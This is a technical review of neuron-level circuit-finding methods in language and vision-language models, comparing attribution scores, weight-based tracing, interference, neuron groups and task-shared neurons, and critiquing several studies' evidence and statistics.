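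Completeness applies the same formula to the opposite test, which sets the selected neurons to their average values and leaves all others unchanged. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

Both measures were nearly perfect with about 200 neurons, counting a neuron twice if it matters at two token positions. The test replaces only neuron activations and leaves all attention heads in place, so the result does not mean that 200 neurons can do the task by themselves.

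Earlier studies found much larger circuits, partly because they used the coordinates of each layer's output instead of the neurons' activations. When Arora and colleagues compared the two, the neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a role that individual output coordinates don't have.

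Their comparison of the two kinds of unit used integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several steps between two activations. This took ten backward passes. Relevance patching took one backward pass and found smaller circuits of the same quality. It also worked without the second sentence of each pair, using zero as the alternative activation.

Different gradient methods can still select very different neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared relevance patching with a version of integrated gradients on six tasks and five models. Of the neurons that at least one method selected for a given task, only 16% were selected by both.

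### Connections from neuron to neuron

Relevance patching can also score the connection between two neurons. In the backward pass, Arora and colleagues start from a later neuron's activation instead of the answer's logit. The result is the part of the later neuron's activation that comes from the earlier one. They divide this by the later neuron's activation and multiply by its score for the answer:

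$$\text{flow}_{i \to j} = \frac{\text{part of } a_j \text{ that comes from neuron } i}{a_j} \times \text{score}(j).$$

Suppose neuron $j$ has an activation of 4 and contributes 2 to the answer's logit. If 1 of the 4 comes from neuron $i$, the connection from $i$ to $j$ contributes 0.5 to that logit.

That figure can include indirect paths through neurons in the layers between. Arora and colleagues got better circuits when they blocked the gradient in those layers, so that each score covered only the direct connection. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, they could keep about a tenth of the candidate connections and still reach over 80% faithfulness.

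The score for a connection between neurons at different positions does not show which attention head carries the connection. Yao and colleagues' routed sufficiency does, but only for one neuron and one chosen head at a time.

Arora and colleagues then traced how the chat version of the model answers 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. For the Dallas question, they kept neurons whose score was at least 0.5% of the total for the five most likely next tokens, which left 257. From these, they picked 23 by hand, using automatically generated descriptions, and sorted them into six groups:

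- neurons for "capital", "state", "Dallas" and "Texas"
- neurons that promote capitals in general
- neurons that promote "Austin"

To test the groups, they multiplied the activations in each by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the Texas neurons, for instance, led the model to name the capital of another state. Changing the activation of a single layer 23 neuron, from the group that promotes capitals, was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

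This is good evidence that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step. It is weaker evidence for the traced connections, because multiplying a group's activations shows how the group affects the answer but not through which connections. Arora and colleagues also chose the neurons by their descriptions and multiplied each group's activations by a single selected factor in the example. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

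### Tracing connections in the weights

Gradient methods need an answer to start from. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, instead look for the components that determine whether a neuron becomes active, whatever the task. The contribution of an earlier component $s$ to the reading of neuron $i$ is its activation $c_s$, divided by the normalisation factor $Z$ at that point and multiplied by the dot product of its output vector $v_s$ with the neuron's input vector $k_i$. Knittel and Pfister score the connection by how much this contribution varies over ordinary text:

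$$R_{s \to i} = (k_i \cdot v_s)^2 \; \text{Var}\!\left(\frac{c_s}{Z}\right).$$

The first factor depends only on the weights. The second is the same for all later neurons, so it can be measured once for each component on a sample of text. Neither factor requires training, a backward pass or a task.

In the running example, the later neuron reads the third coordinate. Its input vector has a dot product of 1 with B's output vector and 0 with A's, so only B can have a connection to it. If B's normalised activation were the same on every input, this connection would also score zero, even though B would supply the neuron's entire reading. A constant contribution can't explain why a neuron is active on some inputs and not on others.

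Knittel and Pfister tested the scores on four GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-0.5B. For each neuron, they kept the highest-scoring upstream components, replaced the others' activations with their averages, and checked whether the resulting reading still distinguished the inputs on which the neuron was clearly active. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, most layers exceeded 0.9 with the top 5% of components kept. With a random 25% kept, the middle layers reached between about 0.70 and 0.86.

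A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 XL has about 378,000 upstream components, counting each neuron and each coordinate of the attention heads' outputs, so 5% of them is almost 19,000. Far fewer matter on any one input. When Knittel and Pfister also replaced the weaker upstream activations in each layer, keeping only the top 5%, the results barely changed.

The test above leaves the rest of the network untouched. In a harder test, Knittel and Pfister masked the low-scoring connections of all neurons in all layers at once, so that errors could build up. With moderate masking, the models predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. With heavier masking, the scores lost their advantage over a simpler ranking by activation variance alone. This happened when the share of components kept fell to between 10% and 5% in the two smaller GPT-2 models, about 15% in the two larger ones, and between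 25% and 15% in Qwen. The test was more demanding for Qwen because its neurons are gated and the masking removed connections from both readings.

These results show that the selected connections are sufficient to keep the neurons working roughly as usual, but not that each connection is necessary. The method traces a pathway only as far back as a head's output at the same position, so it doesn't identify which neuron at an earlier token wrote what the head copied. The largest model tested had 1.5 billion parameters.

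### Connections that do not help

A strong connection in the weights may have no useful function. Some components affect each other only because their directions in the stream overlap. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) defines interference as connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

They trained a transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters, small enough to examine connection by connection. They replaced its feed-forward neurons with the features of a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the feed-forward layer using units that are easier to interpret. Multiplying the weight matrices gave the direct effect of every token, position and feature on every other unit it can reach, about 331 million connections.

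The largest direct connection from the token "IN" to any output token goes to "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this connection affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

To find such cases, Turner and colleagues measured each connection's effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is how much the model's output probabilities change without the connection. Helpfulness is how much the model's loss, or prediction error, rises without it. The connection from "IN" to "utions" is harmful, but it is about a thousandth as effective as the strongest connections from "IN", because other contributions keep "utions" from becoming a likely prediction.

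Across the model, helpful and harmful connections occurred at all sizes. Size was sometimes informative, as with a feature that responds to Chinese text, whose largest connections promoted parts of Chinese characters. Effectiveness was a better guide. Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only 0.01, and the most effective connections were almost all helpful.

Knittel and Pfister's score is partly protected against interference, because a strong alignment adds little to the score if the upstream component hardly varies. But the score measures how much a connection influences a neuron, so a harmful connection can still score highly. Their test on whole models shows that the discarded connections matter little, but it doesn't show that the remaining ones help.

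Turner and colleagues also describe a case where scoring connections one at a time would be misleading. A feature that responds to line breaks in computer code receives its largest positive direct inputs from the token's position. It also receives position information through attention, and the two inputs almost exactly cancel, so their sum is nearly constant. A variance score would rank both inputs highly because each varies a good deal, but together they explain little about when the feature is active.

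The study can't show how common interference is among the neurons of a large model, because it uses features in place of neurons and its model has only one layer and no normalisation. Measuring helpfulness also takes a lot of computation. Even for this one-layer model, Turner and colleagues estimated it only for samples of connections, using a billion tokens of text for one sample. Removing interference still left a complex network, since nearly half the sampled connections were helpful on average, which would mean well over 100 million in the whole model.

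### Groups of neurons that work together

Shilov and colleagues, whose six-neuron "an" group appears in the discussion of ablation, looked for groups without choosing tasks in advance. They started with ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. For each prompt, they scored every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B at the last token by

$$\left| a\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial a} \right| ,$$

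where $\hat{y}$ is the model's own most likely next token. They kept the top five neurons in each layer.

Shilov and colleagues then counted how often two neurons made the list for the same prompt. Neurons that are listed often will also appear together often by chance. If two neurons were each listed for 10,000 of the ten million prompts, independently of each other, we would expect them to appear together for about 10 prompts. The researchers therefore linked two neurons only if their count was far above the number expected from their separate frequencies. They then used a standard algorithm to divide the network of links into groups of strongly linked neurons. They ran the algorithm at six levels of detail, because some groups are much larger than others, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.

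A shared list is not proof of joint work, so they tested the groups by ablation on ten million new prompts. A group passed on a given prompt and set of layers if it met three conditions:

- Removing the group changed the prediction substantially.
- Removing all the feed-forward neurons in those layers, except a few that are important on a large share of prompts, also changed it substantially.
- Keeping the group and those few neurons, while removing the rest of the layers' neurons, left the prediction almost intact.

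Without the second condition, any group would look sufficient in layers that hardly matter for the prompt.

At least one group passed in at least one layer on 10.3% of the prompts, and a single group accounted for twelve or more layers on 3.3%. A language model labeled 42% of the groups as completing common phrases, 20% as suppressing particular words, and only 4% as retrieving facts or computing something.

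Shilov and colleagues repeated the search on a tenth of the data with different scores and found that the choice of score made a large difference to the share of prompts on which a group passed.

| Score used to select neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 9.94% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Length of the write | 2.74% |
| Size of the activation | 2.72% |
| Groups from the first row with their neurons shuffled | 2.91% |

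The two scores that ignore everything after the neuron did no better than shuffled groups. This result, from ordinary text rather than templates, is some of the clearest evidence that what later components do with a neuron's write matters for finding the right neurons. Nearly 3% of prompts passed the tests even with shuffled groups, so a prompt can pass without a meaningful group.

The groups show which neurons matter on the same prompts, but not how information passes between them. Shilov and colleagues mention that a group that copies names may work with attention heads that detect repetition, but they haven't tested this. They scored and ablated neurons only at the last token, so they would miss neurons that prepare information earlier in the prompt. At each level of detail, a neuron can belong to only one group, even if it has a role in several. Because the score is a gradient estimate,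 saturation and cancellation can also keep a neuron off the list.

### The methods side by side

The table includes path patching and the head-conditioned score for comparison.

| Method | Pathways covered | Task or paired inputs | Cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | all routes from a neuron to the answer, added together | an answer; pairs optional | two forward passes and one backward pass per pair | saturation and cancellation |
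| Relevance patching | routes to the answer or to another neuron, with attention weights fixed | an answer; pairs optional | the same for neuron scores, more for connections | effects on where heads attend |
| Weight-based tracing | direct steps into a neuron | neither | activation statistics from sample text, then one multiplication per connection | whether a connection helps any prediction |
| Effectiveness and helpfulness | single connections between units | neither, but needs a large text sample | up to a billion tokens for a tiny model | connections that matter only in combination |
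| Community discovery | no separate routes, only groups that matter on the same prompts | neither | a forward and a backward pass for each of millions of prompts, plus ablations | earlier tokens and the heads between neurons |
| Path patching | any chosen route | paired inputs | at least one run per route and pair | routes left out of the test |
| Head-conditioned score | from important heads into a neuron, then straight to the answer | a task with correct answers | one run per selected head and example, after a search of all heads | later components that read the write |

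## Do different tasks rely on the same neurons?

A ranking for one task doesn't show whether the model needs the same neurons for other tasks. One way to find out is to list the top neurons for each task and group them by the lists they appear on. Masking one group at a time and testing the model on every task then shows which tasks it does worse on without each group.

Wang and colleagues ran this test with HONES, which scores a neuron by how far its direct effect falls when they disturb a task's important heads. They listed the top 1% of neurons for each of four tasks (question answering, reading text, captioning and retrieval). Sorting these neurons by which lists they appear on gives 15 groups: four for a single list, six for two lists, four for three, and one for all four.

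Most of the selected neurons were on only one list, but a substantial number were on several. Two random lists of 3,500 neurons from LLaVA's 352,000 would have only about 35 in common.

The 1% cut-off makes the groups somewhat arbitrary. A neuron just inside the top 1% for captioning and just outside it for retrieval counts as a captioning neuron, even if it matters almost equally for both.

### Neurons on one list

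The table gives the relative drop in performance in LLaVA-1.5-7B and then in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in per cent. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Neurons masked | Question answering | Reading text | Captioning | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only on the question-answering list | 5.90 / 14.80 | 1.50 / 1.90 | 1.50 / 2.10 | 1.30 / 0.60 |
| Only on the reading list | −0.50 / −3.40 | 6.50 / 9.20 | −0.40 / −0.90 | −0.60 / −0.25 |
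| Only on the captioning list | 0.50 / 2.35 | −2.00 / −3.80 | 6.20 / 7.35 | −0.20 / 0.10 |
| Only on the retrieval list | 0.30 / 1.95 | −2.30 / −2.70 | −2.70 / −2.90 | 2.72 / 1.80 |

Masking a group of neurons almost always hurt that group's own task the most. The exception was Qwen's retrieval group, where masking hurt question answering slightly more than retrieval. Masking either the reading or the captioning group hurt its own task and, if anything, helped the other, a pattern like the double dissociation that Rahman and colleagues found for SUM and MAX.

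Some of the improvements are too small to mean much, since masking random neurons also improved LLaVA's captions by 1.1%. The larger ones are more convincing because they occur in both models. For instance, masking the retrieval neurons improved reading and captioning by 2.3% to 2.9%.

### Neurons on several lists

The next table compares each task's own neurons with the shared group that damaged the task most. The random groups have as many neurons as that shared group, and their figures are averages over ten draws.

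| Task | Own neurons | Most damaging shared group | Drop from that group | Neurons on all four lists | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 5.90 / 14.80 | question answering and retrieval | 10.70 / 26.01 | 1.40 / 4.10 | 0.20 / 1.25 |
| Reading text | 6.50 / 9.20 | question answering and reading | 9.80 / 12.50 | 0.20 / 3.90 | 0.80 / 1.70 |
| Captioning | 6.20 / 7.35 | question answering, reading and captioning | 14.30 / 16.12 | 3.90 / 5.25 | −1.10 / 2.25 |
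| Retrieval | 2.72 / 1.80 | question answering and retrieval | 6.30 / 3.41 | 1.20 / 0.95 | 0.10 / 0.38 |

In every row, the shared group did more damage than the task's own neurons, and far more than random neurons. The neurons that appear on all four lists did much less damage, so there is no sign of a set of neurons that every task depends on heavily.

All the most damaging groups include question answering, which Wang and colleagues describe as a hub for the other tasks. This may be because its important heads are spread more widely across layers than those for the other tasks, so it may share some heads with each of them. HONES uses the heads to score neurons, so tasks with the same heads will tend to get similar lists of neurons.

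Another possible reason is the wording of the answers. Retrieval requires "Yes" or "No", and so do many of the questions in VQAv2, the dataset used for question answering. A neuron that promotes these words could appear on both lists even if the two tasks use the image differently. Repeating the analysis without yes/no questions would test this.

When Wang and colleagues mask neurons shared between tasks, they report the effect only on the tasks whose lists include those neurons. So we don't know whether masking the neurons shared by question answering and retrieval would also damage captioning.

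We also can't treat each group's drop as its share of the task. The eight groups that include a given task make up its whole top-1% list, so we can compare the sum of their separate drops with the drop from masking the whole list. For question answering in Qwen, the separate drops add up to 64%, but masking the whole list caused a drop of only 36.5%. The sum was also larger in six of the other seven cases, but not for question answering in LLaVA. Neurons in different groups may depend on one another, so that masking either group breaks the same computation. It may also be that the questions a damaged model still gets right are easy ones that it continues to get right after further masking.

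Masking a few groups of neurons improved performance on a task for which HONES had ranked those neurons in the top 1%. In LLaVA, masking the neurons shared only by captioning and retrieval improved captioning by 2.8%. In Qwen, masking those shared only by reading and captioning improved reading by 2.3% and captioning by 1.3%. The HONES formula can select neurons that make the correct answer less likely, and these groups may contain some of them.

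### What the groups promote

To see what the groups contribute, Wang and colleagues projected the output of LLaVA's feed-forward layers onto the vocabulary, with and without masking, and listed the tokens whose scores masking lowered the most. The table gives some of these tokens for three of their examples.

| Task | Own neurons | Most damaging shared group |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text | "transcribe", "text", "reads" | pieces of the text in the image, "SANS" |
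| Captioning | "The", "A", "main" | "boats", "dock", "lake" |
| Retrieval | "Yes", "True", "Match" | "trains", "tracks", "rural" |

In these examples, task-specific neurons mostly support the form of the answer, and the shared neurons support its content. The retrieval example also suggests that the neurons shared with question answering matter for more than promoting "Yes" and "No".

It may also explain some of the improvements. Neurons that push the output towards "Yes" or "Match" are useful in retrieval, but the same write could interfere with captioning because the answer direction is different.

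However, each task has only one example, and projections from early layers may be unreliable. Averages over many inputs would show whether the division between form and content holds generally.

### Hiding the text in the images

The strongest evidence that a group's importance depends on the input comes from captioning. All 12,000 images contain text, because Wang and colleagues needed it for the reading task. They suspected that this text made the models use reading neurons when writing captions. To test this, they covered the text with plain patches and masked two of the groups again, leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged.

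| Neurons masked | LLaVA, text visible | LLaVA, text hidden | Qwen, text visible | Qwen, text hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by question answering, reading and captioning | 14.30% | 4.37% | 16.12% | 7.68% |
| Shared by question answering and captioning | 5.00% | 11.00% | 6.10% | 13.25% |

The order of the two groups reversed in both models. The group that includes reading lost more than half of its effect, and the other group's effect more than doubled. The instruction and the models' weights were the same in both conditions, so neither can explain the change.

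A task can change a neuron's effect by changing the neuron's input, how later layers use its output, or which answer counts as correct. Hiding the text didn't change the correct captions, so the first two are the main candidates. Neurons that respond to text may be less active when there is none, which would be a change in input. The other group's increased effect is harder to explain this way, since the patches only removed information. Without text to describe, the models may rely more on the neurons that captioning shares with question answering.

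The increase could also come partly from reporting drops as percentages. If hiding the text lowered the intact model's score, the same absolute loss would be a larger percentage of it. Wang and colleagues give only relative drops for this experiment. They also didn't cover equally large areas without text, which would show whether the change depends on hiding text or on hiding any part of the image. Recording the neurons' activations and the attention of later heads would help separate changes upstream of the neurons from changes downstream.

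### A table that repeats earlier results

Wang and colleagues also report testing the shared groups on other datasets, using GQA for question answering, TextVQA for reading, and Flickr30k for captioning and retrieval. They conclude that the pattern is stable, but the four largest drops duplicate Qwen's main HONES results, probably by mistake.

| New dataset | Shared group masked | Reported drop | Whole list in Qwen, original images | Same shared group in Qwen, original images |
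|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | question answering and retrieval | 36.50% | 36.50% | 26.01% |
| TextVQA | question answering and reading | 21.00% | 21.00% | 12.50% |
| Flickr30k, captioning | question answering, reading and captioning | 24.80% | 24.80% | 16.12% |
| Flickr30k, retrieval | question answering and retrieval | 5.35% | 5.35% | 3.41% |

The table for the new datasets omits the model's name. The code page from Wang and colleagues has instructions for running the masking test but no explanation of the match. Unless they explain it, this table can't count as evidence that the groups generalise.

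A sound test on new data would be valuable because lists of important components often depend on the examples used to find them. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits often fail to transfer to new kinds of data. Its method repeats the search on random subsets of the data and leaves out neurons or connections that are not selected consistently. The same check would show how many HONES neurons stay in the same group when the search images change.

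### When is a neuron specific to a task?

Appearing on only one of four lists is a weak form of specificity. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures it more directly, in text-only models. It covers six tasks:

- adding two-digit numbers
- evaluating logical expressions
- completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives an object
- answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects
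- answering easy science exam questions
- answering hard science exam questions

The five models are Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with its instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3-4B. For each example, the researchers selected the top 10% of neurons by a gradient-based score. A task's circuit is the set of neurons that were in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. The researchers then set the neurons in each circuit to zero and tested the model on every task.

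If $D_t(C)$ is the drop in accuracy on task $t$ when circuit $C$ is missing, the specificity gap is

$$\text{gap}_t = D_t(C_t) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{t' \neq t} D_t(C_{t'}).$$

For example, if a task's score falls 50 points when its own circuit is removed and an average of 20 points when one of the other five is removed, the gap is 30 points. The researchers also measured necessity, which compares the damage from removing a circuit with that from removing a random set of neurons of the same size. A value near 0 means that removing the circuit does little or no more damage than removing the random set, and higher values mean that it does more. They repeated the analysis with whole feed-forward layers and attention heads in place of neurons. The table gives averages over all models and tasks.

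| Units and ranking method | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 0.50 | 26.8 points |
| Heads and whole layers, integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and whole layers, relevance patching | 0.11 | 5.4 points |

Different tasks depend on many of the same feed-forward layers but on largely different neurons within them. The overlap between two tasks' neuron circuits (the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either) was at most 0.19, except for the easy and hard science questions, where it was between 0.35 and 0.56. Using average activations instead of zero widened the gaps slightly, to 36.1 and 30.7 points.

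In Llama-3.2-3B, three attention heads and 14 feed-forward layers belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. From the last token, one of these heads directs much of its attention to the digits in the addition task, to "true" and "false" in the logic task, and to the people's names in the name task. A head that matters for several tasks can therefore supply later neurons with different information in each.

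The neurons are only partly specific to their tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a task's own neurons eliminated all of the model's accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of it on the three multiple-choice tasks. Removing another task's neurons still eliminated 26% to 31% of its accuracy on these four tasks. The model's circuits also range from about 170 neurons for the hard science questions to almost 6,900 for the questions about colours, so some of the differences in damage may be due to size. When the researchers took the top 30% of neurons for each example instead of the top 10%, the average gaps fell to 18.1 and 14.8 points.

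A list for a whole task can also miss neurons that matter on individual examples. In Gemma 2 2B, a task's neuron circuit was on average about 9% as large as the list for a single example. In the name task, removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. The researchers repeated the test with features from sparse autoencoders and found a result that probably explains this. Removing the 256 features common to at least half of the examples did no harm, but removing each example's own top features made the correct name far less likely. They conclude that the common features represent the sentence template and that different features select the name in different examples.

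To call a neuron specific to a task, we would need to know both how high it ranks for that task and how much other tasks depend on it. Wang and colleagues provide some of this evidence for neurons on a single list, but not for their shared groups. Their scores are averages, so we also can't tell whether a neuron matters on most examples or has a large effect on only a few.

The text-only results may not carry over to larger models or to tasks like captioning. None of the models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* has more than 4 billion parameters, and none of the tasks requires a long answer.

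### Scaling the selected neurons

If a neuron's write affects a task, strengthening or weakening it might improve the model. Wang and colleagues multiply each selected neuron's activation by a factor $\lambda_i$, which changes its write to

$$\lambda_i\,a_i\,v_i .$$

A factor of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, and a factor of 0 masks it. They learn the factors separately for each task by minimising the average over examples of

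$$\mathcal{L}(x, y; \lambda) + \beta\,\text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\Vert\,p_{\lambda}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the scaled model's error in predicting the correct answer. The second grows as the scaled model's predictions $p_\lambda$ move away from the original predictions $p$, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The model's own weights stay fixed. For each task, the scaling applies only to neurons from its most damaging shared group. The factors are learned on 2,000 images and tested on 3,000 others.

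| Method | Average score, LLaVA | Average score, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5723 | 0.6259 |
| Doubling every selected neuron's activation | 0.5773 | 0.6291 |
| Best single factor for all selected neurons | 0.5870 | 0.6311 |
| Learned factors for random neurons | 0.5718 | 0.6253 |
| Learned factors without the KL term | 0.5780 | 0.6281 |
| Learned factors with the KL term | 0.5946 | 0.6403 |

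Learned scaling improved all four tasks in both models, but the gains were modest. Question-answering accuracy, for instance, rose from 65.2% to 67.3% in LLaVA and from 67.5% to 69.1% in Qwen. Learning scaling factors for the same number of randomly chosen neurons didn't help on average, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the gains.

Wang and colleagues tested the gains in LLaVA by repeatedly drawing 500 test examples at random, and they report *p* < 0.001 for every comparison. This doesn't fit their figures for question answering, where learned scaling beat doubling by 1.25 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.96. If the draws follow a bell curve, doubling would score higher in about one in ten, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.2. With all 3,000 examples, the standard deviation would be about 0.4, so the gain is probably real, but the reported significance is not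 reliable. They also appear to have chosen the groups from masking results on the same test images, which could slightly inflate the gains.

Even a real gain wouldn't show that the account of pathways is right, because training can use any effect a neuron has on the answer, whichever heads feed the neuron or read what it writes. In the running example, doubling neuron A's write raises the answer's logit by 2.0 if the later head attends to it and by 1.0 if the head attends elsewhere. Training would favour a larger factor in both cases. Training can also improve the model by shrinking the write of a neuron that lowers the answer's logit.

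Random neurons are a weak comparison because many of them write very little on the task, so scaling them can't change much. The experiment has no comparison with neurons chosen by mean activation, QRNCA, or HONES without heads, although earlier masking tests included all three.

Some of the gains may also come from learning how people word the answers in one dataset. When Wang and colleagues applied the learned factors to other datasets without further training, the average score rose from 0.510 to 0.515 in LLaVA and from 0.570 to 0.573 in Qwen, about a fifth of the original gains. Learning new factors on 20% of the new data raised the averages to 0.526 and 0.579, while learning factors for random neurons made no difference. Adjusting the selected neurons is therefore a useful way to adapt the models to new data, even if the original factors transfer only partly.

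A better test of the pathway account would be to learn factors for the same number of neurons from the same layers, with similarly large writes, but chosen without using the heads. If the HONES neurons still produced larger gains, that would be evidence that choosing neurons through the heads helps. To test whether the gains depend on those heads, researchers could disturb the heads in both the original and the scaled model and check whether the difference between them shrinks.
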